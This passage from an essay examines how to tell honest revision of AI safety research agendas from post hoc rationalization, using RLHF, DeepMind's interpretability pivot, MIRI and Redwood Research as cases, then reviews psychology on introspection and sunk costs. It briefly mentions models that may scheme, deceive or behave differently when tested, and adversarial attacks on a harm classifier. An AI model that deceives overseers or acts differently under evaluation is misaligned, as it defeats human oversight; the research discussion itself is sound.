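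Lewis suggests looking at who makes the claim. If people who knew the opera before they thought about human welfare favor it much more often than people who thought about human welfare first, one of the groups is probably biased. Similarly, someone could ask whether specialists in regulation, who have no attachment to interpretability, also consider it the best way to improve regulation. Insiders might know something that outsiders don't, but then outsiders should tend to agree with them as they learn more.

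Lewis also looks for cases where a new belief should have changed people's recommendations but didn't. Some supporters of animal charities became convinced that the far future matters most, and then argued that animal charities were best for the far future as well. They should at least have started to prefer the animal charities with the largest long-term effects, but they usually kept recommending the same ones. Lewis admits making the same kind of argument for global poverty charities.

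### When the innocent explanations conflict

Adding up the signs is a poor way to judge a team because they aren't independent. A team that honestly revises its plan after a disappointment is likely to show several at once, because it is describing two plans. If all six signs were independent, and each were one and a half times as common among rationalized justifications as among sound ones, a funder who initially thought rationalization was 30% likely would reach 39% after one sign and 83% after six.

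A combination of signs is stronger evidence of post hoc rationalization when the innocent explanation of one sign rules out the innocent explanation of another. A team can reasonably say that its benefit will take decades to observe, or that recent evidence led it to a new benefit. It can't easily say both about the same benefit, because recent results can't have revealed a benefit that will leave no observable trace for decades.

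One-sided accounting is harder to defend when any project could claim the same benefit. The team's argument requires the good effects to depend on its own work, but if any other project would have trained students, much of that benefit would have happened anyway too.

Suspicious convergence is most damaging right after a failure. A team whose detector has just performed poorly might announce that the same project is the best available way to influence policy. The usual defense of such a coincidence is that technical success and policy influence are closely correlated. If they are, the detector's failure should have lowered the team's estimate of the project's influence on policy, and the team needs to explain why the estimate went up.

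## How to tell honest revision from rationalization

Warning signs such as a shifting justification can't separate a team that has learned something from one that is making excuses, since both change their story after a failure. An outsider can get further by comparing what the researchers said and did before the change with what they said and did afterwards. Five questions help, and papers, posts and staff lists usually answer at least some of them:

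- Did the researchers announce the change, with a date?
- Did they concede what the old claim got wrong?
- Did they name the evidence that changed their minds?
- Did the work, staff or budget change, or only the justification?
- Does the new theory of impact rule anything out?

Suppose the team with the poor lie detector decides that its project is now mainly about training researchers. If it announces this in March, a reader can check that the bad test results came in February. If it quietly edits its website instead, newcomers will think training was the original purpose. The team should also get credit for conceding that the detector does little better than chance, since it could have kept making the old claim to less careful funders. If it names its evidence, others can judge whether that evidence supports the change. The failed test, for example, is a reason to stop believing in the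 detector, but it doesn't show that the project trains researchers well.

An announcement is weak evidence of honest revision, though, because a skillful writer can announce a change, admit a small error and cite a result while the team carries on as before. Moving three of the team's five engineers to teaching is stronger evidence, because the team gives up engineering work to act on its new belief. If the team also says it will close the project if fewer than five students a year stay in the field, anyone can count those students a year later. Unchanged work is weaker evidence of rationalization, because the same daily work may honestly serve the new purpose as well as the old one.

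### What Christiano wrote about RLHF, and when

These questions are hard to apply to RLHF because Christiano says his main reasons never changed. He published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on January 25, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote that he still stood behind his justification for his work from 2017 to 2020. The test is therefore whether he gave the same reasons before anyone knew how RLHF would turn out.

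For the central reason, he did. In early 2016 he described on his blog a scheme called ALBA, which alternates between two steps: people train an AI system with their feedback, then use copies of it to help them give better feedback to a stronger system. Learning from human feedback was only one part of the scheme. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the first major RLHF paper, by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, mentioned concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values, and said that being able to communicate people's real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing them. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested a version of the second step, now called iterated amplification, on toy algorithmic problems. When OpenAI announced its first RLHF results on language models in 2019, it said it wanted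 to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans."

The retrospective fits this record. Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, perhaps fatally, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF to remove that obstacle and to get people working on the fixes. He remembers planning a language model version for the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification for the end of that year, and says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

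Other reasons in the retrospective have no such early record. Neither Christiano nor his critics cite a text from before ChatGPT in which he defends RLHF as a way to avoid an overhang. He may well have believed this at the time, but the reasons he wrote down in 2016 and 2017 are better evidence of why he did the work. Readers can still judge the overhang argument on its merits.

### Habryka's objections

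Habryka and Christiano disagreed in the comments about the size of RLHF's effects and about what people had said earlier. Habryka recalled arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had thought a large commercial effect unlikely, because if RLHF were that profitable, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka wanted to call him out on this, but admitted that he might be misremembering and suggested going back through their old comments. Christiano answered that his team had worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially. Neither quoted an old comment in that exchange, so their disagreement about what had been said still rested on memory.

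They also disagreed about ChatGPT itself. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano thought people were excited mainly because OpenAI had trained the model to hold a conversation, made it easy to use, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He guessed that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example dialogues, would have had a very similar effect.

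Readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for evidence in OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, with supervised methods, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. One reader had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, while ChatGPT seemed better almost at once. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgments, because OpenAI trained it on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and the two models may have learned from different data.

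A few weeks later Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began to insult and threaten its users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka relied on this guess to conclude that RLHF made the difference between a product companies could sell and one they couldn't. Another reader thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot and the reader had not seen this in other models trained without RLHF.

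Ngo later added a figure from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The researcher Beth Barnes noted that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same people who were judging it. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo first said that even a much lower figure would show how important RLHF was, then conceded that Barnes's point could plausibly bring it "a long way down".

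Settling the matter would have required releasing two chatbots built on the same model, one with RLHF and one without, to a public that had seen neither, and nobody did this. Christiano's belief that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT is convenient for him, but without such a test it isn't clearly wrong. If supervised training would have done nearly as well, though, RLHF also deserves little credit for making ChatGPT better behaved, and more of the case for it has to rest on the harder research it was supposed to make possible.

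### Did the next step come?

Ngo attacks this part of the case. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards the "next thing" in overseeing AI systems. "To a first approximation," Ngo writes, "this next thing never came." He says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of designing principled ways for people to check what AI does. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI that were more principled, and neither went very far. He also says the early RLHF papers differ little from the work someone with good foresight would have done to make AI as capable as possible.

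If Ngo is right, the plan failed, or at least has produced far less than its supporters hoped. Whether they tried to carry it out is better evidence of their sincerity, and they did try. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the proposal for debate in 2018, the same year as the amplification experiments. In 2021 Christiano's former team at OpenAI combined RLHF with a simple form of amplification to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, that people who read a debate between two language models answered questions about a hidden text correctly 88% of the time, against 60% for people without one.

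Nobody outside OpenAI can say how the team divided its time between such work and making RLHF ready for products. Christiano writes that some of his team began applying the results in production, and that this work eventually moved to another team. Ngo's suspicion would be much more plausible if 5% of the hours went to the next step than if 40% did. Internal plans and timesheets would show the split, but published papers can't, because a small side project and a team's main effort may each produce one paper.

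Marks, the Anthropic team lead, gives another defense, that researchers need a simple method before they can tell whether a complicated one adds anything. Christiano made a related point in 2023. He thought that before anyone had built RLHF, it was hard to convince most audiences that it would fail in some speculative way. Both are good reasons for doing RLHF first, but researchers can keep giving them indefinitely. They become less convincing with each year a team spends polishing the simple method after it works well enough to compare with others. Christiano says his own team had a result that seemed ready for production by its second paper on language models, in 2020.

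Christiano then left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, about a year before ChatGPT, he was at the Alignment Research Center, looking for ways to align future systems. One reader of *What just happened?* thought his departure counted against the idea that a wish to pull important levers had drawn people like him to RLHF. Ngo replied that the returns diminish after a few years at such a company, so people leaving is not very inconsistent with his view. Ngo may be right, but his explanation fits both staying and leaving, so neither is strong evidence for it.

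Ngo's complaint about the retrospective is stronger. He calls it defensive and points out that the original version, which assessed RLHF's impact just after ChatGPT's release, did not mention ChatGPT. Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments, and long afterwards added a footnote that refers to it. He also conceded some things without much prompting, including that debate had needed much larger models than he expected, but he did not conclude that the work had been a mistake. A commenter named Lukas was not persuaded that the retrospective was a rationalization. Lukas said that to show this, Ngo would have to find arguments so bad, or so inconsistent over time, that an honest attempt to weigh the effects couldn't explain them.

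A reader also reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, who rarely approves of such work, had praised one of the follow-up papers to the early RLHF research. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realized their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this did move him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

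The retrospective also rules some things out. Christiano says that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He lists the kinds of work he does think worthwhile, such as getting correct answers in areas where people can't easily judge the results, and merely making a chatbot more pleasant is not among them. He also says that most of the benefits he claims aren't real if training on human evaluations can't work at all for powerful systems. He doesn't believe this, partly because he thinks nobody has shown that such training will probably produce deceptive systems despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make deception plausible but can't show that it is 90% likely rather than 50%. The question may be impossible to settle until powerful systems exist.

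Christiano's record gets this much attention partly because he wrote his thinking down. Ngo thanks him for doing so in enough detail to trace, and notes that almost no one else who shaped the field has published a retrospective. Readers who compare researchers by their documented mistakes will therefore be hardest on those who recorded the most of their thinking.

### Google DeepMind turns away from reverse-engineering

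Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its theory of impact in several dated steps. In 2024 it trained and released hundreds of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable features. In March 2025 Smith, Nanda and colleagues published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether these features helped with a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They wanted a detector that also worked on kinds of request it had not seen in training.

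Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. It worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests, where classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did clearly worse. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team announced that it would give such research lower priority but keep the tools for uses such as exploring what a dataset contains.

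In September 2025, Wiblin reported Nanda's doubts about the field's most ambitious goal. On December 1 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described the change as a pivot made over the past year and admitted mistakes in the earlier research. The next day Nanda opened his talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with case studies that had influenced how he thought the team should work. Readers can therefore compare the reasons given in December with results published nine months earlier, an unusually good record that would have been hard to produce afterwards.

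The new approach depends on proxy tasks, such as stopping a current model from behaving differently in tests. Researchers can carry out these tasks on today's models, and the results should show whether they are getting closer to a goal for future ones. Google DeepMind's team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, or reading the model's written reasoning. It designs new methods only when these fail. Segerie had complained in 2023 that interpretability research was rarely compared with ordinary methods in this way.

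A technique fails a proxy task if it does worse than a well-written prompt. The test is weaker when researchers choose the task after they have a finding, which the team allows for exploratory work. Suppose that a useless technique has a 10% chance of beating the baseline on any one task by luck. If researchers try ten independent tasks and report the best result, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. If they must then repeat the success on a new task chosen in advance, the chance of passing that test is again 10%.

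The theory rules out less when applied to the whole team. The Google DeepMind team says that its work includes much that isn't mechanistic interpretability, and that it chooses problems by comparative advantage, meaning what its members can do better than others. So if prompting solves a problem, the team has succeeded, even though interpretability contributed nothing. This is a sensible way to run a safety team, but someone who suspects a rationalization will notice that after their main method disappointed them, the researchers concluded that their existing skills suited the new mission well and invited others to join.

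The work does seem to have changed. Mostly the same people wrote the negative results and the December post, so the team largely stayed together while it changed direction. Its budget is not public. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability across the field, but this does not show how many people the team moved to this work, or what they worked on before.

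### Whether the evidence supports the change

Other interpretability researchers didn't question the team's honesty, but some thought it had drawn the wrong conclusion. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that real understanding of a model helps most when its behavior isn't enough to settle a question, such as whether it is scheming. He compared this understanding to stepping through a program with a debugger, and cruder methods to printing a few values and guessing. He also thought real understanding was more likely to carry over to future models.

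Gao argued that the ambitious program does have a measure of progress. Researchers can propose that a small circuit inside a network performs a task, disable everything else, and check whether the network still performs it. The smaller the circuit that passes this test, the better the explanation. In 2025 he and his colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they forced most of a network's connections to be zero, the circuits for some simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks of similar ability. Such networks are very inefficient to train, so this is still a long way from explaining a leading model.

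Gao's reply shows a gap in DeepMind's evidence. The harmful-request test is a good reason to doubt sparse autoencoders as a tool for that job, but a much weaker reason to give up on reverse-engineering, which researchers might achieve with other tools. The team's broader disappointment rests on its judgment of a whole field's progress, which outsiders can't check as easily as a benchmark. The evidence only partly supports the team's change of direction, but the team can still be completely honest about it.

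Later critics worried about how the proxy tasks would affect research. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, endorses the pivot but warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. For example, a technique might stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without stopping it from noticing. The technique would still score well if researchers only looked for mentions.

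The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, sees a problem in having two standards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a number. Researchers who look inside a model do extra work but compete with people who skip it, so only the projects that do best on the number will survive. One example is a method that uses a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that the description may include things that aren't there, so the method could improve a safety score while teaching researchers something false about the model. yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding or to results.

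This choice seems too strict. A team can keep two records, as long as it doesn't use a success in one to excuse a failure in the other. But the criticism does identify a risk. If DeepMind's researchers begin to answer a poor result on a proxy task by saying they learned a lot about the model, they will have returned to the justification they gave up in 2025.

### A standard for the whole field

The same pressure for practical results has reached the wider field. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose to judge interpretability by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it describes an action and how well that action has been tested. A method for correcting a model's factual errors, with instructions and test results,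 scores high on both criteria, while a paper that "could inform safety research" scores low.

The paper reports that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of submissions. A single reviewer's objection was enough to count a submission, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the papers were useless. But these papers were submitted to a workshop on this very subject, and the rest of the field may do worse. The paper also cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

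The proposed standard would rule out a lot. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other, and they want comparisons with prompting and ordinary training. They even make a policy claim testable by saying that interpretability helps regulators if it makes new kinds of oversight feasible, or makes monitoring cheaper than blunt measures such as halting a model's deployment. A team that claims to help regulators could therefore say which audit became possible, or how much less an audit now costs. They acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the hardest case, which is showing that a model contains *no* dangerous mechanism.

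As a revision, though, the paper concedes less than DeepMind did. DeepMind reported that a favorite method had lost to a simple probe, while the paper says that the main thing missing is a way to evaluate research, not better methods. The paper also counts better performance as a success, so the influence of induction heads on state space models meets its standard. But that influence is poor support for someone who had justified the research by its benefits to safety.

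The paper exempts exploratory work from having to be useful at once, and discusses David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical results. The exemption is reasonable, but a team could use it to excuse any single project. A funder could prevent most of this by asking the team to say beforehand which of its projects are exploratory.

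### MIRI and Redwood Research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had spent most of its existence on mathematical research into alignment, made a larger change than either company. At the end of 2020 it announced that the research program it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had seen the public and politicians become more willing to discuss the danger. It hired people for the new work and parted ways that year with its agent foundations team, which had done much of the mathematical research.

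MIRI's change of strategy looks like honest revision on almost every count. It replaced a direct route with an indirect one, but it did so openly and gave up the research it was best known for. The main gap is in the evidence, because from 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research secret by default for fear of helping others build more capable AI. Outsiders therefore can't check how that research failed or whether someone else should have continued it. The new theory has a clear goal, an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and MIRI has said openly that the odds are poor. That makes failure hard to interpret, since several years without an agreement would fit both a good plan with poor odds and a bad plan.

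Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, corrected a single project. In 2022 its researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool the classifier and the researchers then train it on them. Their paper reported that this roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new example, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed.

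About four months later, Redwood published a second post about the project, reporting that the system still failed on randomly chosen examples, that adversarial training had not reduced this failure rate, and that some of the remaining failures were egregious. Redwood also added a note to its original announcement, calling the tone "overly positive" given the results. Redwood did not claim to have shown that the approach can't work, since poor training choices might explain the outcome.

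The second post did mention an indirect benefit, saying that the project had been valuable as a learning experience. Almost any project could claim this, and on its own it would be a clear example of a benefit found after a disappointment. But Redwood said in the same sentence that the project had produced much less alignment progress than hoped. Readers could see which benefit Redwood had originally sought and how far the project had fallen short of it, so the later claim did not mislead them.

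### The answers side by side

| Question | RLHF (Christiano) | Interpretability (Google DeepMind) | MIRI | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, with a date? | No change of purpose to announce; dated defense in January 2023 | Yes, in March and December 2025 | Yes, in 2020 and January 2024 | Yes, in September 2022 |
| Old claim conceded? | Partly: schedules and the model size debate needed, but not the value of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
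| Evidence named? | Partly: ChatGPT only in comments and a later footnote | Yes for sparse autoencoders, less for reverse-engineering as a whole | Partly: much of the failed research is secret | Yes |
| Work, staff or budget changed? | His own work did, before ChatGPT; the team's division of time is unknown | Work did; budget unknown | Work and staff did | Unclear: Redwood later moved to other research, but perhaps for other reasons |
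| Anything ruled out? | Yes, but the main test may have to wait for powerful AI | Yes for single techniques, less for the team | Partly: clear goal, but failure is hard to interpret | Hardly, but Redwood claimed little for the new benefit |

Christiano's column has the fewest clear answers, partly because he hasn't changed his mind. Someone who keeps an old theory has no change to announce and no reason to move staff, whether the theory is right or the person is stubborn. His early writings are good evidence that he didn't invent his central reason afterwards. To judge whether he was right to keep it, it would help to know what he would have accepted in 2017 as a sign that RLHF was doing more harm than good. None of the early papers includes such a test, and neither he nor Habryka has cited one from their old conversations.

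## How well researchers judge their own agendas

Arguments about RLHF and interpretability keep returning to what researchers say about their own reasons. Old papers and posts can confirm some of these accounts, but a funder often has only the researcher's word. Psychologists have tested how well people know why they chose something, and how much their wishes and past efforts affect their judgment. Most of their subjects were students, shoppers or online volunteers, so the results apply to alignment researchers only by analogy.

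### Reasons people give for a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe why they made a choice, so they name a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. In the best-known experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

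In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing related words raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

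An alignment researcher might sincerely say that she chose interpretability because it will make AI safer, when in fact she chose it because of a friend's enthusiasm. She would give the safety reason because it is the obvious one for doing that work.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the stocking experiment shows this. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she will end up with the one on the right. But she is correct to say that she chose on quality, because position only affected the order in which she looked. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that skeptics have confused a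 decision process with its psychological causes.

This is a better defense of the shopper's honesty than of her choice. A researcher who joined the first agenda she came across may also have judged it on its merits, but she might have joined a different one if she had come across the agendas in a different order. A funder can believe her stated reason and still ask what she compared the agenda with.

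Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' explanations.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided the problem of position in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

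According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, people explained choices they hadn't made with as much emotion, detail and confidence as their real choices. Interviews afterwards suggested that they had missed the switch and weren't just too polite to mention it. The team later got similar results with jam and tea. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) also secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements. So the effect isn't limited to faces, but people in these experiments had only seconds or minutes to form a view and little reason to care about it. A researcher who has spent five years on an agenda couldn't be persuaded that she had worked on a different one. Still, the experiments show that detail and confidence aren't evidence that an explanation is true.

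### When people do know their own reasons

The most careful recent experiments had more favorable results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they worked out from the choices.

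The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.57 when people chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Decision scientists who read a description of the task with the homes had expected only 0.44.

People might have worked out their reasons by looking back at their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, even without being paid for accuracy. They apparently knew something about their own thinking that an observer couldn't infer from their behavior.

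Only between a third and half of participants correctly identified how they had combined the features, for example by considering only the most important one. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. A funder therefore can't tell which researchers describe their own reasoning accurately by asking them how self-aware they are.

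Reporting how one chose an agenda is also harder than reporting how one chose a home. The participants knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose, made many similar choices in a row, described them immediately afterwards, and had nothing to gain from any particular answer. A researcher chooses an agenda once or twice in a career and may describe the choice years later to someone who might fund more of the work.

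### What researchers admit about themselves

Some alignment researchers have publicly described motives that had little to do with impact. Segerie was looking for a way to "recycle" his mathematical background. He admits in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that he went into the field "without asking too many questions" and then steered too many other people towards it.

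In *What just happened?*, Ngo observes that work that seems important for the world tends to bring money, prestige and proximity to power, and admits that this was "a large part of why I joined OpenAI". He expects that most people who joined before him cared less about prestige, but that similar emotional drives warped their reasoning, as did the company's social life once they joined.

These statements are evidence that such motives affected at least two careers. People seldom invent embarrassing motives for themselves, so an admission is stronger evidence than a denial, which people would be equally likely to make whether or not they wanted prestige. But two admissions aren't enough to tell how common the motives are, and the people who made them are unusual because they had already turned against what they once did.

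Nisbett and Wilson's warning also applies to confessions. Someone who now thinks a job was a mistake may find an unflattering motive more plausible than the one they gave at the time. Segerie's story supports his argument that too many junior researchers go into interpretability, and Ngo's supports his argument that incentives distorted the whole field. Segerie presents his account as a reconstruction, which is a reasonable way to describe a memory of one's own motives.

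Neither admission is a confession of rationalization in Schwitzgebel's sense. Ngo says prestige was a large part of his reason, so he may also have sincerely believed he could do good at OpenAI.

### Telling wishes from prior beliefs

People can also know why they chose an agenda and still judge it too favorably because they want it to work. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence and concluded that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer. They reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it.

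In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, who had less at stake, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild.

If Kunda is right, wishes should distort judgment most where the evidence is ambiguous. A researcher who badly wants her lie detector to work will struggle to believe in it after it misses half the lies in a fair test. She will find it much easier to believe that her paper has made colleagues take deception more seriously, because a few have told her so and she has no data on the rest.

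Apparent motivated reasoning may be ordinary reasoning from different starting points. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters murder. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. This may not be bias, because people with good reason to believe something should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

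Two unbiased people who follow the rules of probability can come to disagree about the quality of a test because they started with different levels of confidence in the technique being tested. Suppose a technique either works or doesn't, and a test of it is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound test is always right, while a worthless one is right half the time. If the technique fails the test, an enthusiast who was 80% confident that it works should drop to 57% and think there is a 29% chance that the test was sound. A skeptic who started at 20% should drop to 8% and think there is a 62% chance that the test was sound.

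Someone who started at exactly 50% has no such excuse, and should still think the test is 50% likely to be sound whether the technique passes or fails. The economist Michael Thaler used this fact in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions on political subjects such as crime and climate change, and had them name a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their figure, and judged whether it came from a truthful source. The direction of the message should have made no difference, but people put more trust in messages that favored their own political party.

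Thaler's result is good evidence that wishes affect judgment beyond any effect of prior beliefs, at least in politics. Experiments on how people respond to news about themselves have been less consistent. Some found that people give more weight to good news than to bad, but Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, did not.

A funder can check whether a research team judges good and bad results by the same standard, even though it can't expect the team to start with exactly 50% confidence in its agenda. If the lie-detector team calls a benchmark unrealistic after its detector fails, the team may simply have good reason to trust the detector. That explanation is much less convincing if the team cited an earlier success on the same benchmark in its grant application.

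### Money spent and skills acquired

A team that has spent three years on an agenda may also be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer tested whether people put more effort into something because they have paid more for it. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theater to pay the normal price of $15 or to get a discount of $2 or $7. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while both discount groups went to about 3.3. There was no clear difference in the second half.

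Later tests suggest the effect is real but modest. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. People were somewhat more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. But *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) found little sign of the effect among households in Zambia that bought water disinfectant. Randomly chosen buyers got a surprise discount after agreeing to a price, and those who paid more weren't clearly more likely to use the product.

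Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) studied a situation closer to a research manager's. Business students played an executive handing out research and development money. Some chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, while others were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then read how the division had done and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave it about $13 million, and the other groups gave between $8 million and $9.5 million.

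A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found that both sunk costs and responsibility for the first decision tend to make people persist with a failing project. Staw thought that people put in more money to justify their earlier choice to themselves. But students who had chosen a division presumably also thought it was the better one, and may still have thought so after one bad report. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009), in *Preference-Based Escalation*, reported that such preferences could explain the effect of responsibility. This is the same difficulty as in the death penalty experiment, since people may stay with a failing project out of pride or because they honestly believe it will recover.

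Staying with an agenda can also be the right decision when another agenda is better. A team that leaves loses the use of many of the skills, code and contacts it has acquired, which is a reason to stay even though the years already spent are gone either way. Suppose an experienced interpretability team produces 10 units of useful work a year. On another agenda it could produce 14 units a year, but only after 18 months of learning in which it produced nothing. Staying yields more over three years (30 units against 21) but less over six (60 against 63). The team should switch only if it expects to have more than five years and three months of work ahead of it.

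Time already spent doesn't count in this calculation. A team makes the sunk cost mistake if it justifies staying by saying that three years of work would otherwise be wasted, but not if it says that nobody else can do the work as well. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether a newcomer with the team's skills and tools should take up the agenda. If so, the team should stay.

The calculation also means that researchers who expect dangerous AI soon have more reason to stick with what they know, even if they chose it badly. Segerie's question about how to recycle his background therefore seems more sensible than he suggests. He advises recruits to work on something other than interpretability, but makes an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in it. His mistake, if he made one, was to stop once he had found a use for his mathematics, without asking whether another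 use would do more good.

Such a calculation still relies on the team's own estimates. A team that wants to stay with its agenda can exaggerate its skills or the time it would need to learn something new, and an outsider will find that hard to check.

### How authors rate their own papers

A survey of machine learning researchers gives some idea of how accurate such estimates are. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. They asked shortly after the deadline and reminded respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of the 9,034 papers it received.

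The authors' predictions of their papers' chances of acceptance were fairly accurate up to 35%. Above that, they had no relation to the outcome, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author gave it 50%. More than 5% of the predictions were 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 25% for every paper would score about 0.19, and someone who always answered 50% would score exactly 0.25. Men averaged 0.40 and women 0.44. Even the senior researchers whom the conference had invited to oversee the reviewing averaged 0.33, worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

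Authors had some sense of which of their papers were better. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, versus 50% by chance. This suggests a funder will learn more by asking a team to rank its projects than by asking how likely each is to succeed.

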